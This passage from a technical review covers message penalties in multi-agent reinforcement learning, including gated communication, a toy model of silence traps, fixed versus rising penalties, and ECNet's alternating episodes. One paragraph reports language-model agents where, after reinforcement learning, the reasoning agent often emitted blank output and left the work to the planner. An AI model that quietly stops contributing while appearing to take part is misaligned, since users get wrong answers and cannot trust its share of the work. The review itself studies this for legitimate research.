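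The average benefit of a message, unlike the penalty, changes during training. It is zero until a receiver understands some of the messages, and later it depends on how well the receiver acts. The benefit also arrives late. In Predator-Prey, for example, the extra reward comes only after a teammate has crossed the grid. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) describes another source of noise. Early in training, a speaker is likely to produce different messages in similar situations, which makes it hard for the listener to connect messages with actions.

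With a Gumbel-Softmax gate, the penalty doesn't depend on the environment at all. It is a term in the loss, and its gradient with respect to the gate's score for "open" is

$$\lambda\, y(1-y)/\tau$$

where $y$ is the soft output for "open" and τ the temperature. The computer can evaluate this exactly for every sampled gate. The gradient for the benefit has to come back from the receiver's own noisy policy gradient, through the receiver's network:

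$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial g} = m \cdot \frac{\partial J}{\partial (g m)}$$

where $J$ is the receiver's objective. At the start, this product is about as likely to be negative as positive, since the message is arbitrary and the receiver's weights are random.

A straight-through gate gets an estimate of the benefit of sending a message even while it is shut, whereas a REINFORCE gate has to send the message to get one. But the estimate applies only to the current message, and the encoder can't improve that message while the gate stays shut.

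The gate also has to learn which messages matter. In Secret, with λ = 0.1 and a value of 3.6 per message, the benefit of the first broadcast exceeds the penalty once receivers get about 3% of that value. But an untrained gate can't distinguish the informed agent from the others, or the first step from the nineteenth. If a random agent sends one message at a random useful step while everyone else is silent, the sender has the secret one time in five. When it does, the receiver can use the message for ten steps on average, which raises the team's mean reward by 0.95 × 10 / 5 = 1.9. The average value of such a message is 1.9 / 5 = 0.38, so receivers have to get 0.1 / 0.38, or 26%, of that value before the benefit exceeds the penalty.

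If every gate is open half the time, the informed agent has probably broadcast already, so an additional random message is worth less than 0.01 even to receivers that understand it perfectly. A penalty of 0.1 will therefore start to close an untrained gate whether or not receivers understand the messages, and closing it is correct at first. The team ends up efficient rather than silent only if the gate learns to pick out the one useful broadcast before all messages stop.

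In *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) describe learning messages and actions together as highly unstable, even without a limit on communication. They argue that combining task reward and penalty in a single objective can leave a team with a poor compromise between the two, even when the team could have sent fewer messages without losing reward.

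### A small model of the race

A simple model shows how the size of the penalty affects the race between a closing gate and improving comprehension. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. The gate opens with probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta)$. Comprehension $q$, the share of messages that the receiver interprets correctly, starts at 0. Each message that it understands is worth Δ. The expected net gain is then $p(q\Delta - \lambda)$, and gradient ascent on it gives

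$$\theta' = \eta\,p(1-p)(q\Delta - \lambda), \qquad q' = k\,p$$

where the prime means the rate of change over training, η is the gate's learning rate, and $k$ is how fast the receiver learns from practice. The model is generous to the team, because the gate always knows the current benefit exactly and without delay.

Sending pays once $q$ exceeds λ/Δ. Until then $p$ falls, and dividing one equation by the other shows how far:

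$$\frac{d\theta}{dq} = \frac{\eta}{k}(1-p)(q\Delta - \lambda)$$

Now divide both sides by $1-p$. Since $1/(1-p) = 1 + e^\theta$, the left side integrates to $\theta + e^\theta$, which equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$. The right side, integrated from $q = 0$ to $q = \lambda/\Delta$, gives

$$\frac{\eta}{k}\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{2\Delta} - \frac{\lambda^2}{\Delta}\right) = -\frac{\eta\lambda^2}{2k\Delta}$$

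By the time sending breaks even, the quantity $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$ has therefore fallen by $\eta\lambda^2/(2k\Delta)$. The table shows the results for a gate that starts half open, with Δ = 1 and η/k = 100. The last column compares the team's time to break even with the time it would take if the gate stayed half open.

| Penalty λ | Fall | $p$ at break-even | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
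| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.1 times as long |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.03 | 8 times as long |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.00001 | 12,000 times as long |

If the receiver understood every message, sending one would bring a net gain of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 in the three cases. But the fall grows with the square of the penalty, so a penalty five times as high produces a fall 25 times as large. A low penalty may therefore cause only a slight delay, while a higher one, still well below the value of a message, stops communication almost completely.

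The fall also depends on η/k, so it is larger when the gate learns quickly compared with the receiver. It is much smaller when the receiver has a head start. If comprehension starts at $q_0$, below the break-even level, the fall is $\eta(\lambda - q_0\Delta)^2/(2k\Delta)$. With λ = 0.5 and $q_0$ = 0.25, $p$ drops to about 0.10 instead of 0.00001. *LazImpa* (2020) follows this logic by penalizing message length only once the agents communicate successfully.

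In this version of the model, every gate eventually reopens because comprehension keeps rising slowly, and $p$ returns to 0.5 when $q$ reaches 2λ/Δ. But a real training run with a penalty of 0.5 would end long before that, and a gate that opens once in 100,000 steps gives REINFORCE almost no messages to learn from.

Silence can become permanent if the receiver forgets. Its network keeps changing as it learns other parts of the task, which may overwrite what it knows about messages. Suppose that comprehension decays at rate δ without practice:

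$$q' = k\,p - \delta q$$

If a team has $q$ below $\lambda/\Delta$ and $p$ below $\delta\lambda/(k\Delta)$, the penalty for a message exceeds its expected benefit, so $p$ falls. Comprehension can't rise past $\lambda/\Delta$, because at that level the team would forget $\delta\lambda/\Delta$ per unit of time and learn only $kp$, which is less. Both conditions therefore continue to hold, and $p$ and $q$ fall towards zero, which makes silence a stable state. A few random messages don't help, because the team forgets what it learned from them before comprehension reaches $\lambda/\Delta$.

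With δ = $k$/10 and λ = 0.3, a team needs $p$ to be at least 0.03 when it reaches the break-even point. Even without forgetting, $p$ would be only 0.028, and forgetting reduces it further. The team therefore never breaks even and goes silent permanently, although it would gain 0.7 per message with full comprehension. With λ = 0.1, $p$ only has to stay above 0.01, and it never drops below 0.4, so the team recovers.

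Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, found the same threshold in a different model. A speaker sees one of $|Z|$ equally likely values and can either send a signal or do something else that earns the team $u$ points. The listener earns 1 point if it guesses the value, so the best silent strategy is worth $u + 1/|Z|$. Cope and McBurney proved that an optimiser will prefer a signalling strategy to this one only if the listener's accuracy on the signals is above $u + 1/|Z|$. This is the same condition as $q > \lambda/\Delta$ if $u$ is the penalty $\lambda$ and $1 - 1/|Z|$ is the value $\Delta$ of a message that the listener understands.

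With ten values and $u = 0.4$, silence scores 0.5 and perfect signalling scores 1. A listener that interprets 40% of signals correctly does four times better than chance, yet the optimiser would still choose silence. Small improvements to the code can't add up, because the optimiser rejects each of them. Cope and McBurney also considered the worst possible starting point, a speaker that always signals to a listener that guesses at random. From there, the optimiser can select any strategy that communicates at all. A team that still sends meaningless messages is therefore more likely to discover a code than one that has already learned to do well without messages.

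### When the sender pays and the receiver gains

So far, the gate has taken the whole benefit of a message into account. If the sender pays the penalty and only the receiver earns the extra reward, silence is the sender's best policy however well the receiver understands it. More generally, let $s$ be the share of the benefit that counts towards the sender's reward:

$$\theta' = \eta\,p(1-p)(s\,q\Delta - \lambda)$$

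The sender now gains by sending only when $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(s\Delta)$, and the fall before $q$ reaches that threshold becomes $\eta\lambda^2/(2ks\Delta)$. With λ = 0.3 and the same values as before, halving the sender's share lowers $p$ at the threshold from 0.03 to 0.0003. If $s\Delta$ is less than λ, the sender never gains by sending, even when the team would.

In the mixed version of Predator-Prey, a predator on the prey earns the same whether or not its teammates arrive, so it gains nothing by telling them where the prey is. Even a tiny penalty makes silence its best choice. In the cooperative version, a predator also raises its own reward by helping a teammate arrive sooner. Sharing weights between agents doesn't remove the problem, because REINFORCE still scores each gate decision by the reward of the agent that made it. A Gumbel-Softmax gate can avoid the problem, because its gradient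 comes through the receivers' networks and includes their gains.

Vijay and colleagues train their REINFORCE gates on the mean reward of all agents, so the training signal includes a message's effect on its receivers. Their formula subtracts the full λ for each message from this mean, but the algorithm in their appendix subtracts each agent's penalty from its own reward before averaging. In a team of five, the algorithm's effective penalty per message is therefore a fifth of λ. Anyone who reuses a published penalty should check which version the code implements.

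*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) assigns rewards and penalties differently. Its two agents share the average task reward, but each is penalized only for its own messages. To choose the right action at each of ten steps, an agent must know its partner's private state, which has three possible values. If both agents otherwise act correctly, one message at the first step raises the partner's expected score from 1/3 to 1 on each of the nine remaining steps, a total gain of 6 points. The sender receives 3 of those points through averaging, while the penalty per message never exceeds 0.025.

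Even with a benefit 120 times the message penalty, Wu and Xiao take precautions against silence. They apply no message penalty until the agents pass performance thresholds, and they deduct 0.05 from the reward of any agent that sends no messages for a whole episode. The penalty for a message is at most half of that, so an agent always loses less by sending one message than by sending none. The deduction gives the receiver something to learn from, though it can't make the message meaningful.

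### Failures that need no penalty

Agents can also fail to communicate when messages carry no penalty, so lowering the penalty won't always help. To check whether the penalty is the cause, a designer can train the same team with λ = 0. If the team does no better than a well-trained silent baseline, either messages don't help with the task or the agents haven't learned to use them.

In a common failure, the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them. Neither can do better by changing its behavior alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls this by its game-theoretic name, a babbling equilibrium. If messages carry a penalty, the speaker can improve its reward by sending no messages.

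Babbling can last even if one agent starts to use the channel slightly and so gives the other something to learn from. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If a single action is best without messages, a message that carries only a little information isn't enough to make another action better, so the listener is right to ignore it. Trainers also often reward randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker's symbols back towards noise.

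Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the training loss to get communication started. The signalling bias encourages the speaker to use all its symbols about equally often overall, but to choose among them less randomly in any given situation:

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -w\,H(\bar\pi) + \big(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of randomness, $\bar\pi$ is the speaker's average choice of symbols over all situations, $x$ is what the speaker has experienced so far, and $w$ is a weight. The target is typically half the maximum entropy. Aiming for zero entropy led to poor solutions in practice.

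The listening bias encourages the listener to act differently when it gets messages:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \bar\pi(a \mid x')\big|$$

Here $x$ is the listener's experience, $x'$ is the same experience without the messages, and $a$ runs over the listener's actions. Neither term rewards useful communication. Most ways of reacting to messages are harmful at first, but they let the speaker's messages affect the reward, and the speaker can learn from that effect.

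Eccles and colleagues tested the biases on two tasks, with 50 runs per setting. In the first, the speaker and the listener each see a handwritten digit, and the listener has to name the sum. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can see treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search for it. The table shows the share of runs that scored clearly higher than agents do without communication.

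| Added to training | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each agent could gain by using the channel better. With the listening bias, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the signalling bias, the listener's rose first. Each bias therefore works by giving the other agent something to learn from. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener didn't help in any of the 50 runs, perhaps because a speaker can earn that reward by sending the same influential symbol whatever digit it sees.

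The biases don't guarantee a good code. In Treasure Hunt, many teams settled on reporting whether there was treasure in one particular tunnel, leaving the other agent to search the other tunnels. The speakers had to send a symbol at every step and received no penalty for it, so these results don't show whether the biases would keep a gate open under a penalty. In the small model, the biases would help by making comprehension grow faster.

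More recent work confirms that the difficulty lies in finding a code. In one of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two robot arms handle a shared object, and only one can see the target. The pair succeeded 94% of the time with a hand-written code of four symbols, but 56% of the time with a learned code of the same size, which was not significantly better than the 49% it achieved without messages. When training started from networks that had already learned to follow the hand-written code, but with a new, untrained message system, success rose to 86%. These networks had also learned to move the arms and had trained for twice as long in total, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the result shows that the channel could carry a good code and that training didn't destroy that code.

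A badly designed task reward can also make agents ignore messages that carry no penalty. In *A perspective on multi-agent communication for information fusion* (Saha, Speranzon and colleagues, 2019), two agents looked for a target among six landmarks. One agent saw only colors and the other only shapes, so they had to combine what they knew. When the reward depended only on their distance from the target, they learned to ignore messages and stay where they were. Both reached the target in 0.5% of test episodes. Adding a large bonus whenever at least one agent touched the target raised this to 61.6%.

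One likely explanation is that until the messages mean something, an agent that moves towards a landmark may pick the wrong one and end up further from the target, a risk it avoids by standing still. The distance reward could work in an easier task with three landmarks and the same size of channel, where it was enough for both agents to reach the target in 98.9% of episodes. In the harder task, the touch bonus alone also produced poor policies.

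Language-model agents can also stop contributing when there is no message penalty. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines a system in which one agent plans and another does the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning agent often produced blank output at intermediate steps and left the work to the planner, which led to wrong answers. The reasoning agent also had much less influence on the later reasoning than the planner did. The paper compares the pair with untrained agents and attributes this imbalance to training.

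## Fixed penalties, rising penalties and a cost in time: what experiments found

If an early penalty stops agents from communicating before they have a protocol, penalizing messages later may help. Kalinowska and colleagues tested this by training pairs of agents with no penalty, with a fixed penalty, and with a penalty that rose as the pair improved. In a fourth version, messages carried no penalty, but the receiver had to give up a move to get one. Both the rising penalty and the lost move preserved the protocol, but the rising penalty hardly reduced the number of messages, while the lost move cut it.

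### A speaker, a listener and a maze

In the experiment, a listener walks through a maze on a 9×9 grid towards a goal whose position it doesn't know. A speaker sees the whole maze but can't move. At each step the speaker sends one of four messages or a fifth symbol that counts as silence. Both agents earn 1 point if the listener reaches the goal within 100 steps, and each step of delay lowers the value of that point by 1%.

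In the main maze, the goal is in one of four corners, nine moves from the start, with two junctions on the way. A second maze has dead ends and five possible goals, and a third has four rooms and 32 possible goals. The listener sees either nothing or the three cells in front of it, with or without a memory. Kalinowska and colleagues trained ten pairs for every setting, each from a different random seed. The table shows the results for the main maze.

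| Condition | Success | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | Pairs learn to reach the goal | One at every step |
| Fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 | Very few pairs learn to reach it reliably | Fewer, if the pair succeeds |
| Rising penalty | About as good as with free messages | Slightly fewer than with free messages |
| Listener gives up a move to ask | About as good as with free messages | About 2.06 with a view, 9.76 without |

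The figures in the last row are for listeners without memory. Such a listener needs two messages if it has a view, one at each junction, and nine if it doesn't, one for each move.

A competent pair could still score above zero under each of the fixed penalties. A speaker that guided the listener with nine messages would net 0.84, 0.49 or 0.06 points after discounting, depending on the penalty. But the total penalty is heaviest when the pair is worst at the task, because an untrained pair usually runs out of time. A speaker that sends a message at all 100 steps loses 0.63, 3.2 or 6.3 points, and the most it could win is 0.92.

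A penalty of 0.05 seemed to work best of the three fixed penalties. More pairs found good routes when the agents had memory, but the best of those pairs still sent many messages. So a fixed penalty made learning harder, and the pairs that still found good routes did not reliably send few messages.

### Why a rising penalty changed so little

Kalinowska and colleagues tried two schedules, both of which start with free messages. One raises the penalty by 0.01 at each stage, and the other goes from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A pair moves to the next stage after 2 or 5 million training steps if it reaches the goal in at least 92%, 95% or 97% of episodes, depending on the setting. A pair that still falls short of that rate after 15 million steps moves on anyway. The more gradual schedule gave better results.

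Under these schedules, pairs kept using the protocol they had learned when messages carried no penalty, even as the penalty rose. Kalinowska and colleagues describe this lock-in but do not test its cause. A likely cause is that the listener gets almost no practice at acting without messages, because the speaker sends one at every step while there is no penalty. The agents choose at random on only 1% of steps, and one random choice in five is silence, so the speaker tries silence by chance about once in 55 nine-move episodes.

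Even then, the speaker avoids the penalty only if the listener happens to make the right move by itself. If the listener stays put, the speaker has to send the message one step later. If it goes the wrong way, the speaker needs extra messages to bring it back. The pair can use fewer messages only if the speaker leaves some out and the listener learns what to do without them. Neither gains much by changing alone, the same kind of problem the pair faced when it had no protocol.

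Two choices in the analysis may make the lock-in look stronger than it was. Kalinowska and colleagues measure conciseness as an average over all episodes since training began, so recent reductions in messages show up slowly. A pair that sent nine messages per episode in the first half of training and two in the second would get the same score as one that sent about four throughout. The researchers also chose which settings to present by how direct the routes were, so they could have left out a setting that greatly reduced messages but caused a few detours. Still, a large fall in messages would have shown up in the settings they presented.

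### Paying with a move

In the version without a penalty, the listener asks for a message by staying still for one step and receives the speaker's message on the next. Kalinowska and colleagues call this situated communication, because the listener can't move while it asks. In one example episode, a listener with a view reached the goal in 11 steps, nine moving and two asking for messages at the junctions.

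The price of a question is small. If $V$ is the reward that the listener can expect from moving on at once, and γ is the discount factor, waiting one step first costs

$$V - \gamma V = (1-\gamma)V$$

With γ = 0.99 and a competent pair, that is about 0.009 points, slightly less than the lowest fixed penalty. But early in training the pair almost never reaches the goal, so $V$ is close to zero, and so is the penalty for asking a question. The penalty grows only as the pair learns to succeed. Time pressure is therefore a rising penalty that needs no schedule, and it can't push the reward below zero. Never asking saves time, but that increases the reward only if the listener reaches the goal.

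This doesn't prove that replacing the penalty with lost time made the difference, because the experiment also changed who decides when to communicate. Under a penalty, the speaker has to work out when the listener could manage by itself, whereas a listener that asks questions makes that decision itself and, if it has a view, can recognise a junction. It can also use the message as soon as it arrives. A separate test suggests that this timing matters. When the speaker had to choose its whole message at the start of the episode, pairs learned more slowly, and pairs whose listener had no view didn't solve the maze at all. Kalinowska and colleagues didn't test a fixed penalty for each question the listener asks, which would have separated the two explanations.

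Asking questions also takes time. A listener with no view and no memory has to ask before every move, so its nine-move route takes at least 18 steps. Listeners that asked reached the goal reliably and used the fewest messages in all three mazes, but in some mazes they took slightly longer routes than listeners in the other conditions.

The experiment used only two agents and small mazes, and information flowed one way. The setup was also unusually well suited to asking questions, because the listener always knew that the speaker had something useful to tell it. In Pynadath and Tambe's helicopter task, by contrast, the transport doesn't know when the escort has destroyed the radar, so it would have to keep asking. Giving up a move to ask suits a receiver that can tell when it lacks information better than one that needs a warning.

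### A penalty that follows accuracy

Two studies of message length show the same trade-off between fixed and rising penalties. In both, a speaker gets one of 1,000 inputs, some much more common than others, and describes it in a message of up to 30 symbols. A listener must then name the input. With no penalty on length, the agents send messages nearly 30 symbols long.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, traced agents' tendency to send long messages to the listener, since even an untrained listener network can tell long messages apart more easily than short ones. They then added a fixed penalty of 0.5 per symbol to the loss. The average message length, weighted by input frequency, fell from 29.4 symbols to 7.2 in the runs that succeeded. But training took longer and fewer runs succeeded, and higher penalties made even fewer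 succeed.

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux tied the penalty to the pair's accuracy instead:

$$L_{\text{length}} = \alpha(\text{acc})\,|m|, \qquad \alpha(\text{acc}) = \frac{\text{acc}^{45}}{10}$$

Here $|m|$ is the number of symbols in the message, and acc is the share of inputs that the listener names correctly, again weighted by how common the inputs are. The high power keeps the penalty near zero until the pair is almost perfect. The penalty per symbol is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy, 0.01 at 95%, 0.064 at 99% and 0.1 at 100%. It also falls if accuracy falls, by more than four fifths between 99% and 95%, whereas the penalty in Kalinowska and colleagues' schedules only rises.

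The second change was an "impatient" listener. An ordinary listener reads the whole message and then guesses. The impatient one guesses after every symbol, and training minimises its average error over all these guesses:

$$L_{\text{listener}} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t} L_{\text{guess}}(m_0, \ldots, m_k)$$

$L_{\text{guess}}$ is the error of a guess based on the symbols up to position $k$, and $t$ is the position of the last symbol. The speaker can lower this average by putting the information first. With both changes, all six runs succeeded, and the weighted average length fell to 3.8 symbols, compared with 2.3 for the shortest possible code.

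The next table puts the two studies together. Their training settings differ in other ways, so small differences mean little.

| Listener | Penalty on length | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Over 29 symbols |
| Ordinary | Fixed at 0.5 | 7.2, with fewer successful runs |
| Ordinary | Rises with accuracy | Close to the limit of 30 |
| Impatient | None | About 20, not weighted by frequency |
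| Impatient | Rises with accuracy | 3.8 |

With an ordinary listener, the rising penalty had almost no effect. That listener relied on only about three symbols, which came at the very end of each message after a long run of filler. When the penalty pushed the speaker to shorten its messages, accuracy fell, which switched the penalty off again. With the impatient listener, the information moved to the front and the filler to the end, where the speaker could drop it one symbol at a time without reducing accuracy.

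This supports the explanation for the lock-in in the maze. A rising penalty removes only the communication that agents can give up in small steps without breaking the protocol along the way. If communicating less would require both agents to reorganise their code at once, they keep the code they have. A fixed penalty avoids this problem because it shapes the code from the start, but in some runs the agents never develop a code at all.

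These games penalize message length, though, not how often agents communicate. The speaker always sends something, so we can't tell from these results whether a penalty that rises and falls with accuracy would keep a communication gate open. It also matters that the penalty drops as soon as accuracy falls, while the agents still have the code they learned.

### When a fixed penalty does no harm

A fixed penalty doesn't always silence agents. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the game Catch, in which a ball falls from the top of a 24×24 screen and a paddle at the bottom must catch it. A high-level agent sees the whole screen but can only advise "left", "stay" or "right". A low-level agent moves the paddle but sees only a 15×15 window around the paddle. Both gain a point for a catch and lose one for a miss.

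Van Seijen and colleagues let the high-level agent choose to send no advice and subtracted a small penalty whenever it sent some. They don't describe a schedule for this penalty. The high-level agent learned to advise on only some of the steps, and the pair still played almost perfectly.

The most important difference from the maze is probably how soon messages became useful. The advice had a meaning before training began because the low-level agent earned a small bonus for following it, so the agent could learn that "left" meant left without waiting for a catch. This receiver resembles the steady partner that Lőrincz and colleagues compare to a teacher.

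In a test without a message penalty, van Seijen and colleagues varied this bonus. With no bonus, the low-level agent ignored the advice and missed balls that fell far from the paddle. With a bonus of 2, it followed every piece of advice and overshot the ball, partly because the high-level agent in that test could change its advice only every second step. A bonus of 0.1 worked well. Without any bonus, a message penalty would probably have penalized advice that the low-level agent wasn't using.

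The agents in Catch also explored much more than those in the maze. At first they chose entirely at random, and the share of random choices fell to 1% over 10,000 steps. A high-level agent that picks at random among three kinds of advice and silence sends advice three quarters of the time, whatever the penalty. In the maze, only 1% of choices were random from the start. Once a speaker there preferred silence, it sent a random message on only 0.8% of steps, which gave the listener very little to learn from.

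The low-level agent could also act sensibly by itself once the ball entered its window. This gave it practice at playing without advice, practice the maze listener didn't get. Van Seijen and colleagues didn't vary these features one at a time under a message penalty, so their experiment can't show which features a designer could leave out.

More recent results also vary by task. Zuo and colleagues compared gated teams trained with a direct penalty throughout to gated teams trained with no penalty. The table shows how often the teams won and what share of possible messages they sent.

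| Task | Win rate, free | Win rate, penalized | Communication rate, free | Communication rate, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, a small coordination task | 100% | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| StarCraft scenario 1o_2r_vs_4r | 83% | 83% | 94% | 34% |
| StarCraft scenario 1o_10b_vs_1r | 89% | 67% | 93% | 26% |

In two of the three tasks, the penalty removed more than half of the messages without changing the win rate. In the third, results varied widely between runs, and without a gate the win rate fell further, from 87% to 44%. A fixed penalty can therefore work, but success in one task doesn't guarantee success in another, even within the same game.

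### Choosing a schedule

The evidence for starting training without a message penalty is fairly strong. Doing so restored success in the maze, and studies of other kinds of pressure found similar results. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), agents using a noisy channel found a shared code much sooner when the noise rose gradually over the first 40% of training than when it was at full strength from the first step.

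It's harder to say how long the free period should last. Zuo and colleagues varied it in 1o_10b_vs_1r, with 4 million training steps in total. They used their own method of removing messages rather than a penalty.

| Steps before the cuts could begin | Final win rate | Final communication rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25% | 1% |
| 1.5 million | 48% | 5% |
| 2.5 million | 77% | 6% |

In each case, the last half million of these steps went into training a network that estimates what messages are worth. Zuo and colleagues conclude that early cuts damage a protocol that isn't yet stable. But their method also stops training on the task reward when the cuts begin, and keeps the agents close to what they have already learned. A team that starts cutting early has therefore trained less on the task, which could explain much of the difference.

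A condition based on performance avoids guessing the number of steps, provided that a silent team can't meet it. A silent team may be able to meet Kalinowska and colleagues' threshold if the listener has both memory and a view. If the three legs of the route are equally long, such a listener could search the corners in turn and arrive after 9, 15, 27 or 33 moves, well within the limit of 100. It would pass a 97% threshold without using any messages. Perfect directions would save it only about 0.10 points per episode, so passing the threshold would be weak evidence that the pair had a protocol worth protecting.

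Wu and Xiao use a better condition in their task, where each agent has to act on its partner's private state. Before the first penalty, the agents have to get at least 85% of these actions right, whereas silent agents would get only a third right. Their choice of symbols also has to become less random, with an entropy of at most 1.5 out of a maximum of 1.95. The penalty then rises from 0 to 0.005 over 12,000 training updates, and to 0.025 over the rest of training. Wu and Xiao didn't compare this schedule with others, and it too starts the penalty after a maximum time even if a pair hasn't met the conditions. This brings back the original problem for the slowest learners, so it would be safer to leave their messages unpenalized and record the run as a failure.

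The highest penalty has to suit the protocol the agents actually use. In the maze, a speaker that sends nine messages breaks even at a penalty of about 0.107 per message, while one that sends two breaks even at more than four times that. The steeper schedule ends with penalties of 0.2 and 0.3. If lock-in keeps a pair at nine messages, it would do better at those penalties by falling silent, although a pair that sends two would still gain by talking. A designer can reduce this risk by recalculating the break-even penalty from the current number of messages before each increase.

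Even an established language can break down under steady pressure to save effort. In *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* (2021), neural agents learned an artificial language and passed it on to the next generation. A built-in preference for less effort led to communication failure, although in one condition the language became more efficient for a while first. A penalty that eases off when performance drops, as in LazImpa, is a sensible safeguard, but nobody has tested it against a one-way schedule in the same task. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, also leaves the best way to add such a pressure to further research.

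For most teams, starting with no penalty and raising it slowly is safer than using a fixed penalty, but it may leave most of the unnecessary messages in place. If the receiver can tell when it needs help, making each request take up a time step is worth trying first. A fixed penalty is reasonable when messages have a meaning from the start or quickly begin to increase reward. A designer who uses one should train several seeds and count the failures, because an average over the successful runs leaves out the teams that never learned to communicate.

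## Alternating free and charged episodes

If training starts with free messages, the designer has to decide when to introduce the penalty. ECNet (Vijay et al., 2021) avoids this decision by mixing free and charged episodes equally throughout training. In charged episodes, each message carries the penalty λ. In Secret, the best version sent 98% fewer messages than a team that always communicates and lost little reward. In Predator-Prey, only one of twelve combinations of network, gate and penalty did as well as the same network without a gate.

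### The procedure

ECNet adds a gate to an existing communication network, such as CommNet. Training repeats five steps:

1. The trainer makes the next episode either free or charged, so that each kind makes up half of the total.
2. A flag in each agent's input shows which kind of episode it is.
3. At every step, each agent's gate opens or stays shut. An open gate broadcasts the agent's message to all its teammates.
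4. An agent that gets no new message from a teammate reuses the latest one.
5. The trainer updates the networks using the task reward and, if the episode was charged, the message penalty.

Vijay and colleagues trained the gate in two ways. With REINFORCE, the trainer subtracts the penalty from each agent's reward and then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i,t} R_i^t \log \pi(a_i^t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i,t} \bar{R}^t \log \pi(g_i^t)$$

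Here $a_i^t$ is the action of agent $i$ at step $t$, $g_i^t$ is the setting of its gate, $R_i^t$ is its own reward from that step onward, minus penalties, and $\bar{R}^t$ is the mean of $R_i^t$ over the team. Each agent therefore learns how to act from its own reward and how to set its gate from the team's mean reward.

In this formula, λ sets the penalty inside the rewards and also scales the gate's updates. With plain gradient descent, doubling λ would double the penalty for a message and also make the gate learn twice as fast. An optimiser that rescales its updates would cancel part of the second effect.

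With Gumbel-Softmax, the penalty is a term in the loss, and the trainer leaves it out in free episodes.

### Why free episodes should protect the protocol

The earlier model of a closing gate and a learning receiver can show what alternation might achieve. Because of the flag, the gate can learn one opening probability for free episodes, $p_f$, and another for charged ones, $p_c$. The protocol is the same in both, so comprehension $q$ grows with practice of either kind:

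$$q' = k\,\frac{p_f + p_c}{2}$$

In free episodes, sending never lowers the reward, so a gate that starts half open in those episodes stays at least half open. Comprehension $q$ therefore grows at a rate of at least $k/4$, even if the agents send nothing in charged episodes. It reaches the break-even level $\lambda/\Delta$ by time $4\lambda/(k\Delta)$, which is at most twice the time it would take with a gate fixed half open.

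Until then the charged gate keeps closing, but it gets only half of the updates:

$$\theta_c' = \frac{\eta}{2}\,p_c(1-p_c)(q\Delta - \lambda)$$

If we divide by $p_c(1-p_c)$ and integrate with $q = kt/4$, we find that $2\theta_c + e^{\theta_c} - e^{-\theta_c}$ falls by at most $\eta\lambda^2/(k\Delta)$ before break-even. The table again uses Δ = 1 and η/k = 100.

| Penalty λ | Gate at break-even, penalty in every episode | Gate in charged episodes at break-even, alternating |
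|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | at least 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | at least 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.00001 | at least 0.05 |

At λ = 0.5, the gate still opens once in 20 steps, so REINFORCE has something to learn from. Alternation also removes the trap in which agents forget an unused code. If comprehension decays at rate δ = $k$/10, practice in the free episodes alone is enough to bring comprehension to its maximum.

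This argument depends on the flag. Without it, the average penalty on a single gate would be λ/2, and alternating would amount to halving the penalty. The argument also assumes that what receivers learn in free episodes carries over to charged ones. This isn't guaranteed, because the flag also lets receivers treat the two kinds of episode differently, and because messages arrive constantly in free episodes but rarely in charged ones.

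### Repeating the latest message

Vijay and colleagues' second technique, message forwarding, makes the two kinds of episode more alike for the receiver. With an ordinary gate, a receiver that gets the secret at the first step has to remember it through 19 steps of blank input. With forwarding, one broadcast at the first step gives the receiver nearly the same input as a broadcast at every step.

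The idea of keeping the last message was already in use in 2020. The architecture in *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020) includes a zero-order holder, an engineering term for a device that keeps its last value until a new one arrives. *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2020) gives each receiver a buffer that stores every teammate's latest message and discards any message that goes too long without an update.

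They did so because a receiver that relies on an old message can choose the wrong action. In one of their examples, a sender's message changes from (2.3, 2.8, 0.2) to (2.4, 2.7, 0.2), where each number adds to the receiver's score for one action. Although the change is tiny, a receiver that still uses the old message picks the second action when the first is now better. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents to keep a wide gap between the scores of their best and second-best actions.

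Forwarding suits Secret well, since the secret doesn't change during an episode. It suits Predator-Prey less well. The prey stays where it is, so a report of its position remains true, but a report of the sender's own position is soon out of date.

### Results in Secret

Vijay and colleagues tried ECNet on CommNet and two other networks. TarMAC uses attention, so each receiver gives more weight to the messages that matter to it. These weights add up to 1. They suspected this might interfere with gating, so they made a modified version, TarMAC-Sigmoid, that weights each message independently.

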